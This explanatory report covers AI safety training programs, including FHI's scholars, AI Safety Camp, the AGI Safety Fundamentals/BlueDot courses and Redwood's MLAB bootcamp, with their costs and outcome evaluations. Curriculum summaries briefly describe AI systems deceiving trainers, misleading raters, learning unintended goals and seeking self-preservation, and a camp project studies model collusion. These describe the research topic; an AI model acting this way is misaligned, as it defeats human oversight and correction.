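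Hadshar also published comments from about 11 of the 19 scholars. Many valued the freedom most, and several also called it the hardest part. One had written a master's thesis in mathematics with little supervision and expected to manage easily. But the thesis supervisor had suggested the theorem to prove, and anyone could check whether a proof was valid. At FHI the scholar could use any method from any discipline and often could not tell whether a project was going well. Another had too many talks and seminars to attend, and a philosopher missed having senior colleagues in the same subject. One scholar thought the program had helped much more with personal growth than with career or impact. Hadshar chose which answers to print and warned that they were probably not representative, so the criticisms may be stronger evidence than the praise.

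Ten scholars left in autumn 2020, and eight made their plans public. According to FHI's *Next steps for departing research scholars*, three of the eight had jobs at FHI. Van Merwijk joined its AI safety team, Cassidy Nelson continued as acting co-lead of its biotechnology team, and Max Daniel took over managing the scholars program. Ondrej Bajgar had an offer to start a doctorate in autonomous intelligent systems at Oxford. The others included Carina Prunkl, who moved to Oxford's new Institute for Ethics in AI, and Ozzie Gooen, who received $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund to run an organisation that works on forecasting and estimation. The program was an expensive way to bring people into technical alignment research, since most scholars went into other work, but FHI had not intended it for that purpose alone.

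The scholars also helped run FHI's Summer Research Fellowship, in which less experienced people spent six weeks on a project with a scholar as mentor. About 300 people applied in 2020 and 27 took part. FHI did not open the fellowship in 2021. A separate scheme paid for up to eight doctorates at Oxford from 2019 and let the students join the scholars program, according to the University of Oxford's *Future of Humanity Institute Scholarship Programme*.

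### Cost, freedom and the host institution

The two designs differ most in what each place costs and in who chooses the question.

| | CHAI internship (2023) | Research Scholars Programme (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 12–16 weeks | 2 years |
| Pay | $5,000 a month at Berkeley | £32,236–£36,609 a year for senior scholars |
| Pay for the whole period | about $14,000–$18,500 | about £64,000–£73,000 |
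| Choice of question | usually a mentor's idea | the scholar |
| Usual result | a paper, if the project succeeds | open |

The Oxford salaries come from *Senior Research Scholar*, an FHI job description for people with at least a master's degree. At $1.30 to the pound, a senior scholar received roughly $84,000 to $95,000 over two years, about as much as five or six interns combined. That is $800 to $900 a week, compared with about $1,150 for an intern at Berkeley. Neither figure includes supervision, office space or an employer's other costs, which were probably larger at Oxford.

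For the same money, CHAI could try out several people and let each discover whether research suited them, though none had long enough to change subject twice. An intern who is given a mentor's problem has a fair chance of finishing something in four months. A scholar may spend that long deciding what to work on, and the time is wasted if the chosen topic is no better than one a good supervisor would have assigned. It is unclear from FHI's record whether choosing their own topics helped scholars, because there is no comparison with similar people who were assigned a question. For most newcomers to technical research, the internship looks like the better first step, since they need to learn how to carry out a project before they can judge which projects are worth choosing.

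Both programs depended on a university, but in different ways. FHI's scholars were employees of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, with university contracts and help with visas. This gave them academic standing and let people come from abroad, but FHI could take only people the university was willing to employ. FHI closed in April 2024. CHAI could pay interns through BERI, so it did not rely on Berkeley for all the money, and it could replace a student or postdoc mentor who left with another the following year. But the internship still needs enough students and postdocs to volunteer as mentors each year, and their research interests largely determine what interns can work on.

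## AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp began in 2018 as an attempt to start newcomers on research with far less supervision than CHAI interns received. Its founders were volunteers in several European countries without the backing of an institute, and most were also new to the field.

### The first camp

The idea for AI Safety Camp came from Linda Linsefors, who became a MIRI intern later that year. She had a doctorate in theoretical physics, had been studying AI safety online for about a year, and wanted people to work with. In November 2017 she went to a London conference on effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good. She was looking for a solution that would also help others in her position. There she met Tom McGrath, a mathematics PhD student. Remmelt Ellen, who managed operations for Effective Altruism Netherlands, joined soon afterwards, and two more organisers joined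 through a Facebook group.

*AI Safety Research Camp* (2018), the organisers' proposal for AI Safety Camp, argued that the field had too few experts with time to train others. The organisers planned to ask each expert for a few hours, first to comment on project ideas and later on draft papers, while teams of three to five did everything else. They expected this to limit the research, because projects that several people can share and finish quickly usually extend earlier work. They accepted the limit because participants might take on riskier questions later.

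The organisers planned a main camp for July and a 12-person trial on Gran Canaria in April. Thirty-two people applied, most of them with good applications, so the organisers booked a whole hostel and held the full camp three months early. They accepted 25 applicants, of whom 21 could come.

The participants formed five teams around the most popular topics and prepared online for about six weeks. They then spent ten days together, mostly on research, and presented their ideas on the fourth day and their results at the end. Halfway through, they tried "research ducking", in which one person explains a problem aloud to a partner. Some found such sessions surprisingly useful, but the sessions took time that teams wanted for research, and the organisers recommended making them optional. Expert advice was hard to arrange because many senior researchers were slow to reply and the organisers did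 not know which specialists to approach until the teams had chosen topics. Most teams had to find their own advisers.

AI Safety Camp reported a total cost of €11,572, or about €550 per participant, excluding some items the organisers paid for themselves. The organisers had hoped that at least three participants would have funding or a research post within a year. They met this target in under a month, when Paul Christiano funded the team working on bounded rationality, the study of how agents with limited computing power should reason. Another team was writing a paper. Only two participants were known to have changed their career plans towards AI safety, because many were already junior researchers or had made up their minds before they came.

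Most of the organisers were exhausted after the first camp. Some of the participants took over and ran the second camp in Prague that October, with seven weeks of online preparation and ten days in person.

### How an online edition works

The fourth, fifth and sixth camps took place online (Holton and Yagudin, 2024, *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*). The camp has since become a part-time program that runs from January to April. It grew from 32 participants in the fourth edition to 130 in the ninth, in 2024. Online teams need no venue or plane tickets, and people can take part from anywhere while working or studying.

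The other large change was in who proposes the projects. At first, participants suggested topics and formed teams around them. Later, mentors proposed the projects, and by 2024 each team had a research lead who proposes the project and does part of the work. Leads don't have to be well known, but they need some research experience. A year of a PhD or an earlier program such as MATS or the camp itself is enough. This lets the camp grow without competing for the few senior researchers other programs depend on, although some leads are still learning how to lead a team.

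The tenth edition, in 2025, shows the whole sequence. People who wanted to lead a project applied by 22 September 2024. The idea did not have to be original, but they had to understand it and explain why it mattered. Everyone who applied on time got at least one call with an organiser, and applicants had until 20 October to improve their proposals. The organisers judged only the improved version, on four questions:

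- If the project succeeds, how does that make the world safer?
- Can a remote team carry out the plan in three months?
- What harm could it do? The organisers rejected any project that they thought would advance AI capabilities more than safety.
- Does the lead have the skill, time and commitment to see it through?

The organisers published the accepted projects on 25 October, and anyone could apply to join a team until 17 November. Leads read the applications for their own projects and chose their teams by 22 December. After an opening weekend on 11 and 12 January 2025, the teams worked for about 15 weeks, meeting weekly and arranging their own hours in between. AI Safety Camp required leads to work at least ten hours a week. The organisers planned final presentations for the last weekend of April. They advised people not to promise anything beyond that date, but encouraged teams that worked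 well together to continue.

Team members committed at least five hours a week in the ninth edition and were expected to work ten by the eleventh, in 2026. Over 15 weeks, this comes to between 75 and 150 hours, compared with 480 for a twelve-week internship at 40 hours a week. In the ninth edition, one member of each team also served as coordinator, scheduling meetings and checking on progress.

AI Safety Camp's *11th edition* lists 27 varied projects, including a test of whether language models collude when they trade in simulated markets and a study of whether a model's internal workings reveal how far ahead it is planning. Another team planned to simulate a market in permits for large training runs. In the simulation, AI companies choose what to train and how honestly to report it, while auditors catch only some of the cheating. The team would compare auctioning the permits with giving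 them to existing companies. Other projects were outreach rather than research. One lead wanted to start a YouTube channel about losing control of AI, and another to recruit artists, teachers and religious leaders to a joint campaign against the harms of AI.

### What happened to participants

The organisers' evidence is mostly lists of successes. Holton and Yagudin quote the organisers' list of alumni jobs, which includes posts at DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood Research and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)*, an outside listing, gives totals of 43 jobs and 10 new organisations. These counts do not show how many alumni would have found the jobs anyway.

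The organisers also tracked grants to projects that began at the camp, and reported a total of $1.4 million by the end of 2024. Almost two-thirds of this went to two projects. An eighth-edition project on policy proposals for high-risk AI received $594,000, and a seventh-edition project arguing that advanced AI is inherently unsafe received $305,000. One commenter noted that the organisers' fundraising page listed only eight papers, six of them from 2021 or earlier.

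The organisers paid the consultancy Arb Research $10,000 to evaluate the camp, and Sam Holton did the work with Misha Yagudin. The evaluation was not fully independent. Arb's directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had attended the camp, and the organisers count Arb among the organisations that grew out of conversations there. The organisers also commented on the report before publication.

Holton and Yagudin tried to estimate how many people became AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have done so. They traced the careers of 101 participants in the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. Twenty-one had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and had published something since, not counting their camp project or work that followed from it. After excluding people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, they counted eight, or 7.9 percent of the 101. They also surveyed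 participants from all the camps. Twenty-four of about 249 replied, and four of them said the camp had been pivotal. If the camp was not pivotal for anyone who didn't reply, the rate would be 1.6 percent.

They settled on 5 to 10 percent, with about 70 percent confidence. To estimate the cost per researcher, they assumed 100 participants a year and used the range of annual budgets the organisers had proposed.

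| Annual budget | 5 percent become researchers | 10 percent become researchers |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $12,000 each | $6,000 each |
| $300,000 | $60,000 each | $30,000 each |

The published cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per researcher is the range between the two middle values. It compares well with the average of $53,000 a year the Long-Term Future Fund was paying people to train themselves. However, the rate comes from cohorts of about 34 people, and the larger editions may attract less committed people. There was also no comparison group, such as applicants who did not get a place. The eight people are probably the best evidence that the camp changes some careers, since Holton had expected to find almost none. The cost per researcher is little more than a guess.

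Holton's estimate of the camp's value depended heavily on his assumptions. He first calculated that $1 million spent on the camp would buy about 333 years of research, assuming $30,000 per researcher and ten years of work from each. Joel Becker, a reader, pointed out that the model Holton was borrowing counts each year of future research as worth 20 percent less than the year before, so even an endless career is worth only five years of present research. Becker added that the model values an engineer's work at a tenth of a scientist's. Holton cut his estimate to about 75 years, and said that a three-year delay before people entered the field would halve it.

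Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, objected that the evaluation ignored people who learned to lead research by leading a camp team, which he considered the scarcer skill. He also noted that some alumni later went through MATS, which makes it hard to divide the credit. One commenter had taken this path, leaving a job to spend four months preparing for and working on a camp project, then attending MATS and living on a research grant. Jan Kulveit argued that the camps had differed too much in format, leadership and participants to evaluate as a single program. Holton agreed that the early camps were different and had relied mainly on the three online ones for that reason.

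### What the camp is for

Before the Arb evaluation, an independent alignment researcher interviewed some participants and mentors and published an assessment on a forum. The researcher had expected the camp to be mainly a way for people to show employers their abilities. After the interviews, the researcher attributed 35 percent of the camp's value to letting people test whether research suited them, 30 percent to showing their abilities to others, and only 15 percent to the research itself. These shares are subjective estimates, but they fit what participants reported. Participants said they knew the camp was short, did not choose their most ambitious ideas, and often valued what they learned about themselves more than what they learned about AI.

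The researcher thought the short, fixed length also affected the kind of research people did. An engineering task can be planned to fit into a hundred hours, but conceptual work often involves weeks of confusion with nothing to show for it, so participants who need a presentable result have reason to avoid it. More supervision might not help, because a mentor's ideas can take an equally unpredictable amount of time. Participants found their mentors less useful than the researcher had expected, since most mentors only gave occasional advice and proofread the final report.

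The interviewees typically had the skills of an early graduate student and had been thinking about alignment for one to three years. The researcher guessed that only 10 to 20 percent of people like this had the time and motivation to apply, and estimated from the number of applications that there were more than 2,000 such people. That would leave room for about one exact copy of the camp, or about four programs that attracted slightly different people. Some participants did not fit this description. One, a 61-year-old writer with a doctorate in symbolic AI, joined a team designing a role-playing game about alignment and left with new contacts and material for a novel.

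The camp's program coordinator replied that he did not think of it as converting money and interested people into useful research, because this suggested that more input would always produce more output. Linsefors later read the post and said it matched her own view of the camp. There is a good case for this position, since a program that helps people decide against a research career has done something useful that counts of papers or new researchers will not show. But donors still need a way to compare the camp with other uses of their money, and when the organisers later appealed for funds, they quoted Arb's figure for the cost per researcher.

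Meeting in person might also matter more for confidence than for research. Participants in the online camps told the researcher that they would probably prefer to work remotely, although they had not tried both. Leech, who attended in 2018, thought he mainly gained encouragement to see himself as someone who could do the work, and guessed that this effect was 20 times stronger in person.

### Funding

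The early camps relied on small donations and volunteers. By 2023 the camp had three paid staff, but that June the organisers had to freeze a year's worth of salaries. The operations coordinator left, and Linsefors and Ellen ran the ninth edition unpaid.

Early in 2024, with 130 participants working on 26 projects, AI Safety Camp published a funding appeal called *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. One donor had given €5,000. Five others had pledged a total of $7,000 through Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, but would get it back unless pledges reached $28,000. That sum would pay for a minimal edition in which the organisers helped project leads get started and then left them to work on their own. The organisers were running out of savings and warned that the program would be hard to restart once they had moved on.

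The tenth edition went ahead, but in December 2024 the organisers were asking for money again. *Funding Case* (Ellen, Linsefors and Kralisch, 2024) set out what they would do with different amounts. For $15,000 they would support 10 projects without running a full program, for $40,000 they would run an edition with 25, and for $70,000 they could pay a third organiser and run 35. For $300,000 they could also pay stipends to participants in 40 projects. According to Ellen's *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, they raised $45,115, enough for the edition with 25 projects.

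Stipends were therefore the main thing the camp went without. The full budget allowed $1,500 for each lead and $1,000 for each team member, if they said the money would help. In the comments on *We don't want to post again "This might be the last AI Safety Camp"* (2025), a reader suspected that stipends made up most of the cost and little of the benefit, and Linsefors calculated that they were 76 percent of the fully funded budget. The organisers had no money for stipends when they invited people to lead projects in 2026. People can work unpaid for ten hours a week alongside a job, but this is harder for those who already work long hours to support themselves.

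Readers disagreed about why large funders held back. One put the chance that they had a good reason at more than 30 percent, and asked whether anyone had written the case against the camp. In the discussion of *Why AI Safety Camp struggles with fundraising (FBB #2)*, one commenter blamed the two organisers personally rather than their political views. Project quality was another issue, since a program that wants to attract well-known project leads may be judged by its weakest team. An organiser replied that the camp was not trying to attract them, but to start collaborations that would not otherwise happen. The organiser added that well-known researchers could find help through MATS or SPAR, another part-time remote program. The variety of projects probably also makes fundraising harder, because a donor who likes the interpretability research may not want to pay for campaigns to stop AI development.

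In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave the camp $90,000 and offered to match up to $110,000 in other donations, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI Safety Camp*. Linsefors had returned to research by then. Robert Kralisch reviewed 31 research proposals for the eleventh edition and accepted 19. The number of projects on stopping or pausing AI, which Ellen coordinated, doubled to 10.

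In late January 2026, Ellen's *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* reported that the edition's funding appeal had raised nothing towards its $20,000 minimum. A later version of the appeal listed up to $50,000 in remaining matching money, which suggests that donors had given about $60,000 since the matching offer began. The organisers wanted $126,000 for salaries and project costs. They also planned to question applicants' research assumptions more rigorously and to develop more projects on slowing AI down. The program has continued, and cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists 13 to 29 November 2026 as the application period for joining a team in the next edition.

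## The AGI Safety Fundamentals course and BlueDot Impact

AI Safety Camp used teamwork in place of most supervision. A reading course needs even less time from experts, because participants study published work instead of producing their own. The best-known, AGI Safety Fundamentals, took 168 people in summer 2021, more than five times as many as the largest MIRI summer program. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of tasks, including ones it was not trained for.

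### From a discussion group to a course

The course grew out of a discussion group on AI safety papers in Cambridge, England. Newcomers could not follow and did not come back, while experienced members had to keep explaining the same basic ideas. In November 2020 Dewi Erwan of EA Cambridge, the local effective altruism group, discussed these problems with Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at the University of Cambridge. Ngo offered to put together a structured curriculum.

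They piloted it from January to March 2021 with ten people who ran AI safety groups in different countries. Ngo and Evan Hubinger, the former MIRI intern, each led a group of five for seven weeks. The participants were also learning to lead groups themselves, so the pilot prepared up to ten discussion leaders for later rounds.

Ngo relied mostly on existing papers, blog posts and videos. RAISE, an earlier attempt at an online course, wrote its own teaching materials and did not succeed. Its organiser later concluded that reusing existing texts made the work orders of magnitude easier, and was perplexed that nobody involved in RAISE had thought of it.

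Some people already in the field had taught themselves from the original papers and posts, and doubted that a course was necessary because they suspected anyone serious could do the same. One of the organisers, who had run the Cambridge discussion group, agreed that people who can do this may well make good researchers. But he argued that even they waste a lot of time working out what to read, and that relying on conversations with experts favours people who are not afraid of looking foolish. Other critics worried that a course about AGI would inspire more people to build it before anyone knew how to make it safe. The organisers answered that most applicants said they wanted to work on safety. The worry became much less persuasive after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and AGI became a regular subject in the news.

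### The summer of 2021

The organisers opened applications for the second round to anyone online. They expected about 50 applications and received between 230 and 268 (their accounts differ). They thought pandemic lockdowns explained part of the demand. They found 28 facilitators and accepted as many suitable applicants as those facilitators could take, which was 168.

The organisers ranked everyone by knowledge of AI safety, machine-learning skill and career stage. They took 15 participants at a time from the ranking, with three facilitators of similar standing, and used a scheduling program to look for three weekly times that each suited one facilitator and five participants. The members of each group therefore started from about the same level, unlike in the old discussion group.

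Each group met by video for an hour and a half a week over seven weeks, after about two hours of reading. Ngo gave an introductory talk on machine learning for people who needed it, and researchers gave five other talks, which drew about 30 people each. After the seven weeks, people could spend about ten hours over four weeks on a project of their own. About 120 of the 168 participants attended at least three-quarters of the discussions.

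The organisers classed 11 of the 28 facilitators as having an undergraduate's knowledge of computer science, and only four as having a machine-learning PhD or professional experience. Those who answered a survey had read about two-thirds of the core readings before the program began. The organisers gave facilitators a guide with discussion questions and offered an hour's training in which they practised handling a difficult discussion.

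The course had 33 groups, with five facilitators taking two each. Facilitators reported spending 2.6 hours a week on the course outside the sessions. Over seven weeks, they volunteered about 860 hours in total, or roughly five hours per participant. A retreat cannot run on nearly so little, because it also has to house everyone and bring researchers to the same place. The course could grow as long as enough people who knew the material were willing to volunteer about four hours a week. Such people were hard to find, and the organisers offered facilitators an optional £800 for the next round.

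Eighty-three participants, about half of the total, completed the final survey. On average, they put their chance of pursuing a career in AI safety at 57.5 percent before the course and 68 percent after it. The organisers asked for both figures at the end because applicants have a reason to exaggerate their interest, but people looking back on a course they enjoyed may exaggerate how much it changed them. Forty-two percent had become more worried about AI, some because they had learned how few people were working on the problem, and 5 percent had become less worried. One participant decided against a career in AI safety after considering it for five years.

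Erwan published a long list of mistakes, many of which he blamed on not having built a team to run the program. The application form asked vague, open questions, and he thought he had probably rejected good candidates who gave one-sentence answers. The scheduling website showed people in India one hour of the day instead of 24. Other participants gave their availability for only the first week, not realising it would apply to the whole course. He did not announce the project details until about week 6, and a talk on how research leads to useful results came near the end of the project period. He held only two social events, although many participants said meeting people was one of the main benefits. Some groups dwindled to nothing, and he thought he should have moved people out of them sooner.

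Most of these problems come with running 33 small groups across many time zones. A retreat avoids them by putting everyone in one house.

### Ngo's curriculum

Ngo revised the curriculum after each round. The late 2022 version, *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, gave an estimated time for each reading and added exercises and discussion questions. The first half of the course explains why people worry about AGI, and the second half covers proposed technical solutions.

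An optional week 0 introduces machine learning. In one exercise, participants work out what would happen to a neural network without its nonlinear step. A network with one hidden layer outputs W₂f(W₁x), where x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and f is a nonlinear function. Without f, the output is W₂W₁x. Since W₂W₁ is just another table of weights, the network can do no more than a linear regression, however many layers it has.

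Week 1 covers what AGI might be and when it might arrive. One reading, Rich Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson", argues that general methods that use more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge of a subject. Ngo concludes from this that people may build AGI while knowing very little about how it thinks. He also asks groups not to spend too long on the forecasts, because most of the course does not depend on them.

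**Week 2** explains how an AI system could end up with goals its designers did not intend. The designers may reward the wrong thing, or the system may learn the wrong goal from the right reward, as Hubinger et al. warned in 2019. Ngo compares this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but gave them desires for other things. The week also covers Bostrom's argument that almost any goal gives a system reasons to preserve itself and gain resources.

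**Week 3** covers how such systems could cause a catastrophe, for example by improving themselves very rapidly or deceiving people during training. It ends with Paul Christiano's overview of the kinds of work that could help.

**Week 4** covers ways to train AI on human behaviour and judgements. In behavioural cloning, a system imitates people, which gives it little incentive to misbehave but makes it hard to do better than they do. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate what the system does, and training favours highly rated behaviour. The system can find good solutions that nobody demonstrated, but it can also earn high ratings by misleading its raters.

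**Week 5** covers tasks too difficult for a person to judge directly. One approach breaks the task into parts that a person can check. In another, called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and a debater caught in any false statement loses. Participants played a version of debate in their meeting and read about its problems in work by Christiano and Beth Barnes, the former CHAI intern.

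Week 6 covers interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Week 7 covers agent foundations, AI governance and careers. Projects follow four weeks later.

In the October 2021 version, interpretability shared a week with MIRI's agenda, and governance had its own week. After a participant from the first round pointed out that the readings on goals now assumed that an AGI would have goals, Ngo replaced one of them with a report that argued for that assumption.

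Participants in 2021 liked having someone choose the readings, though a few found the texts too philosophical and wanted more about current machine learning. Many were still confused about some of the central ideas at the end. Ngo did not intend the course to teach programming or machine learning, and he sent people who wanted these skills to other courses. He also wrote a sequel for people to read on their own, *Alignment 201 curriculum*, in which he warned readers not to assume that researchers agreed on which approaches were useful.

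The organisers adapted the model for people interested in policy. In 2021 the governance groups used different readings for the last three weeks, and the later *AI Governance Course* had eight weeks of its own readings and a four-week project.

### The study of the 2022 course

The nonprofit BlueDot Impact took over the course in August 2022. According to its *Blog*, it published a study of the round that began in early 2022 on 20 May 2024. The study's title includes "5→37% working on AI safety".

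The organisers had received 450 applications and offered 342 places, and the study follows all 342 people. Staff judged from their applications, CVs and career plans that 18 were already working on AI safety at the start. Staff then looked for each person on LinkedIn, personal websites and blogs, and surveyed alumni in January 2024. BlueDot Impact counted 123 people who were by then working on AI safety more or less full-time, which is 36 percent of the 342 and slightly below the figure in the title.

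The definition was loose. Staff looked for signs that a person's work was motivated by AI safety, so the results depended heavily on how people described themselves. BlueDot did not report how many people answered the survey or whether it counted full-time students. The study's original title described the alumni as having an impact. Erwan changed it after a reader objected that the study could only show how many people identified as working on AI safety, and that people can have an impact in other ways.

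The increase from 18 to 123 does not show how much the course caused. Everyone in the study had applied for a course on AI alignment, and 85 of the 105 additional people had said in their applications that they wanted to work on AI safety. People often apply for a course like this when they are already planning a change. If the people in the study were as young as the 2021 participants, whose median age was 24, many would have been about to start a career anyway. There were also many more jobs in the field by 2024. The number would therefore have risen among equally interested people who never took the course too, perhaps by a lot.

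BlueDot could have used the 108 applicants who received no offer as a rough comparison group, searching for them online in the same way. But the organisers had presumably turned down the weaker applicants, so the comparison would have made the course look more effective than it was. Choosing among borderline applicants at random would have solved this problem. Comparing how often people who came every week and people who soon dropped out entered the field would have been another check, but the organisers had no reliable record of attendance in 2022.

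BlueDot's causal claim was narrower than the title suggests. Twenty of the 105 had shown no interest in an AI safety career when they applied. BlueDot compared their earlier plans with what they did next, read their survey answers, and concluded that most of the 20 would not have entered the field without the course. This conclusion is more credible than the headline figure, but some of the 20 had not made any career plans and might have become interested in AI safety anyway.

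The course cost about £440 per student, or about £150,000 in total if that figure applies to all 342 places. That is about £7,500 for each person who changed direction if the course was responsible for all 20, and nearly £14,000 if it was responsible for only 11, the smallest majority. These costs are similar to the estimate for AI Safety Camp, but BlueDot counted any full-time work on AI safety, while the camp's evaluators counted only researchers.

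BlueDot believed the course had helped the other 85 find useful work sooner, and some comments from 2021 support this. One participant would otherwise have spent another year or two reading papers only occasionally. Another had already decided to quit a job to spend more time on AI safety, and found that a fixed weekly meeting made the move easier to plan. The study does not estimate how much time people saved. This is probably the most important missing number, since the course seems to have accelerated far more careers than it redirected.

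### BlueDot Impact

The people who ran the AGI Safety course at EA Cambridge had also organised a course on alternatives to animal protein. They set up BlueDot Impact as a separate organisation to concentrate on courses, according to its announcement. BlueDot moved to London in 2023 and moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026.

In 2022 the organisers found facilitators by sending last-minute messages to people they knew, and a shortage of facilitators limited the size of the course. By 2024 BlueDot employed teaching fellows, who worked at least half-time and led five to ten groups each. Candidates for these jobs had to lead a mock discussion. BlueDot also automated most of the scheduling and admissions work. Running a course took one person three months of full-time work in 2022, but only about a fifth of one person's time by 2024.

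In 2026 BlueDot offered the following courses, all online and free.

| Course | Hours | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| The Future of AI | about 2 | a first introduction, without a group |
| AGI Strategy | 25 | the risks of advanced AI and what could reduce them |
| Technical AI Safety | 30 | current techniques and their gaps |
| Frontier AI Governance | 40 | laws and policies for advanced AI |
| Biosecurity | 30 | preventing and responding to pandemics |
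| Technical AI Safety Project Sprint | 30 | a project with weekly mentoring |

Most people begin with AGI Strategy, which they can take in five days or over five weeks, according to BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*. Each day or week has three hours of reading and writing and then a two-hour video discussion with about eight other people. BlueDot now teaches the arguments about risk and the technical research separately, though Ngo had put them in one course. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* strongly recommends taking AGI Strategy first but does not require it. BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* describes a course that takes six days or six weeks.

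BlueDot Impact's totals are hard to reconcile. Its timeline gives 400 participants for 2022, although the outcome study reports only 342 offers for that year's alignment course. The timeline then gives 900 people trained in 2023, 3,500 in 2024 and more than 10,000 by 2026. If the first three figures are for single years, they add up to 4,800, which would fit the probably outdated "over 5,000" that was still elsewhere on BlueDot's website in 2026. The AGI Strategy page gives both "10,000+ alumni" and 12,000 people trained. These totals include the biosecurity and governance courses, and BlueDot does not explain whether someone who takes two courses counts twice.

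BlueDot Impact's claims about jobs raise a similar problem. In 2026 it advertised that 25 percent of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months. For 10,000 graduates, that would be 2,500 people, yet on its technical course page BlueDot claims only that hundreds of its alumni are working to make AI go well. The percentage may cover only recent graduates, or it may use a broad definition of "impactful."

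BlueDot raised $5 million in 2024 and $25 million in 2025, which let it expand beyond teaching. By late 2026 it also ran in-person programs for people who had decided to enter the field, and made four kinds of grant. Rapid grants pay for small projects and events. BlueDot raised their limit to $10,000 after giving out the first $50,000, and later to $20,000. Career transition grants, for people leaving a job to enter the field, range from $20,000 to $200,000. Grants for journalists and other media creators and for new projects have the same range. The whole 2022 course cost about as much as the largest of these grants, at $1.30 to the pound.

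BlueDot Impact has also tried a "startup studio", which recruits people to start organisations, beginning with one to stockpile protective equipment for pandemics. In the same announcement, it explained its fast growth by saying that it estimated about 2,000 people worked full-time on AI safety, and that it wanted 100,000 by 2030. A course of 25 to 40 hours could reach that many people, but most would need much more training before they could do the work.

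### Versions run by student groups

Anyone could reuse the curriculum, and in 2021 the organisers offered materials, guides and advice to people who wanted to run the course locally. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2023), a nonprofit that supports local groups, recommended the alignment and governance curricula to group organisers. It also linked to a version in which participants do all the reading during a weekly two-hour session, so no preparation is needed.

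Student groups have since adapted the course. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week reading group with no work between meetings, and experienced teaching assistants lead its small sections. Much like Ngo's curriculum, it begins with machine learning, the likely course of AI development, and the two ways a system can acquire the wrong goals. Later weeks cover technical approaches and policy. The group also planned an online version for the summer.

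BlueDot allows groups to copy its discussion documents and most of its software, but does not host the software for them. In 2026 it published rules to stop people from confusing local courses with its own. Under these rules, a group may issue certificates for its own course "based on the BlueDot Impact curriculum", but not for completing the BlueDot course itself. It may not claim to be working with BlueDot without an agreement between them. BlueDot also wrote a sample announcement for a university seminar to show what is acceptable. BlueDot's student totals probably leave out people in these local courses, since it neither admits them nor issues their certificates.

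## The bootcamps and machine-learning courses of 2022

At the start of 2022, someone could finish AGI Safety Fundamentals convinced that advanced AI was dangerous but still not know how to build or modify a neural network. This mattered more as the field turned to empirical alignment research, which consists of experiments on trained models. Someone who understood the arguments but could not run an experiment had little to offer a team hiring engineers.

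As late as 2023, participants in one bootcamp told its organisers that their undergraduate courses had not covered the transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models. In a report on that bootcamp, Kathryn O'Rourke and Callum McDougall called hands-on engineering experience "a massive bottleneck" for people starting a career in AI safety.

Two nonprofits tried to teach these skills in 2022. Redwood Research brought small groups to Berkeley for three weeks at a time, and the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco paid about a hundred students to study online over the summer.

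### Redwood's bootcamp

The Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) first ran from 3 to 22 January 2022. Redwood Research organised it with Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong. The organisers expected to invite about 20 people, according to their call for applications, *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*, and 28 took part. They covered travel, housing and food, and lent each participant a desktop computer set up for machine learning.

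Buck Shlegeris, who had recruited for MIRI before moving to Redwood Research, designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of the coding school App Academy. For three weeks, participants programmed in pairs for about eight hours a day, five days a week with an optional sixth, and also had daily lectures and readings. Redwood warned that not everyone would finish each day's exercises, and preferred people to understand the material deeply rather than rush through all of it.

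Shlegeris had participants write many small programs instead of reading papers or trying to reproduce whole ones. He believed people learned much faster this way because they found out sooner whether they had understood something. A beginner who tries to reproduce an entire paper and gets the wrong result may spend weeks looking for the mistake.

In the first week participants used PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, to write their own versions of the basic parts of a neural network and the algorithms that train it. In the second they rebuilt two language models, GPT-2 and BERT, from scratch. In the third they trained transformers on various tasks and analysed the results. Anyone who could stay for a fourth week could do a project.

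Rebuilding GPT-2 means writing each of its steps, the most important of which is attention. The model represents every word as a vector, a list of numbers, and attention lets each word collect information from other words. The model gives each of these words a score s and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, so the weight of word j is e^(s_j) divided by the sum of e^(s_k) over all the words. If, for the word "it", "dog" scores 2 and "ball" scores 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and "it" receives information mostly from "dog". In GPT-2 a word can draw only on itself and earlier words, because the model has to predict what comes next. BERT can use the text on both sides because it fills in missing words. Someone who has written the attention step can also read and change the attention weights in a trained model.

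The participants also implemented methods for choosing the next word. In nucleus sampling, for example, the program keeps the most likely words until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold, and discards the rest. If four words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and the threshold is 0.9, it keeps the first three, whose total is 0.95, and picks one at random in proportion to its probability.

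Arthur Conmy was surprised by the result of an experiment he ran at MLAB. He rewarded a language model for producing full stops, using a training method that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Before the training, the model continued the phrase "Good morning" in varied ways. Afterwards, three of ten continuations ended in long rows of full stops, as he had intended, but by his count the other seven were about politics, including mentions of President Trump and David Cameron. He wondered whether news stories had shorter sentences and therefore more full stops, but did not find this convincing. People on AGI Safety Fundamentals read about such unintended results of training, while Conmy saw one in a model he had trained himself.

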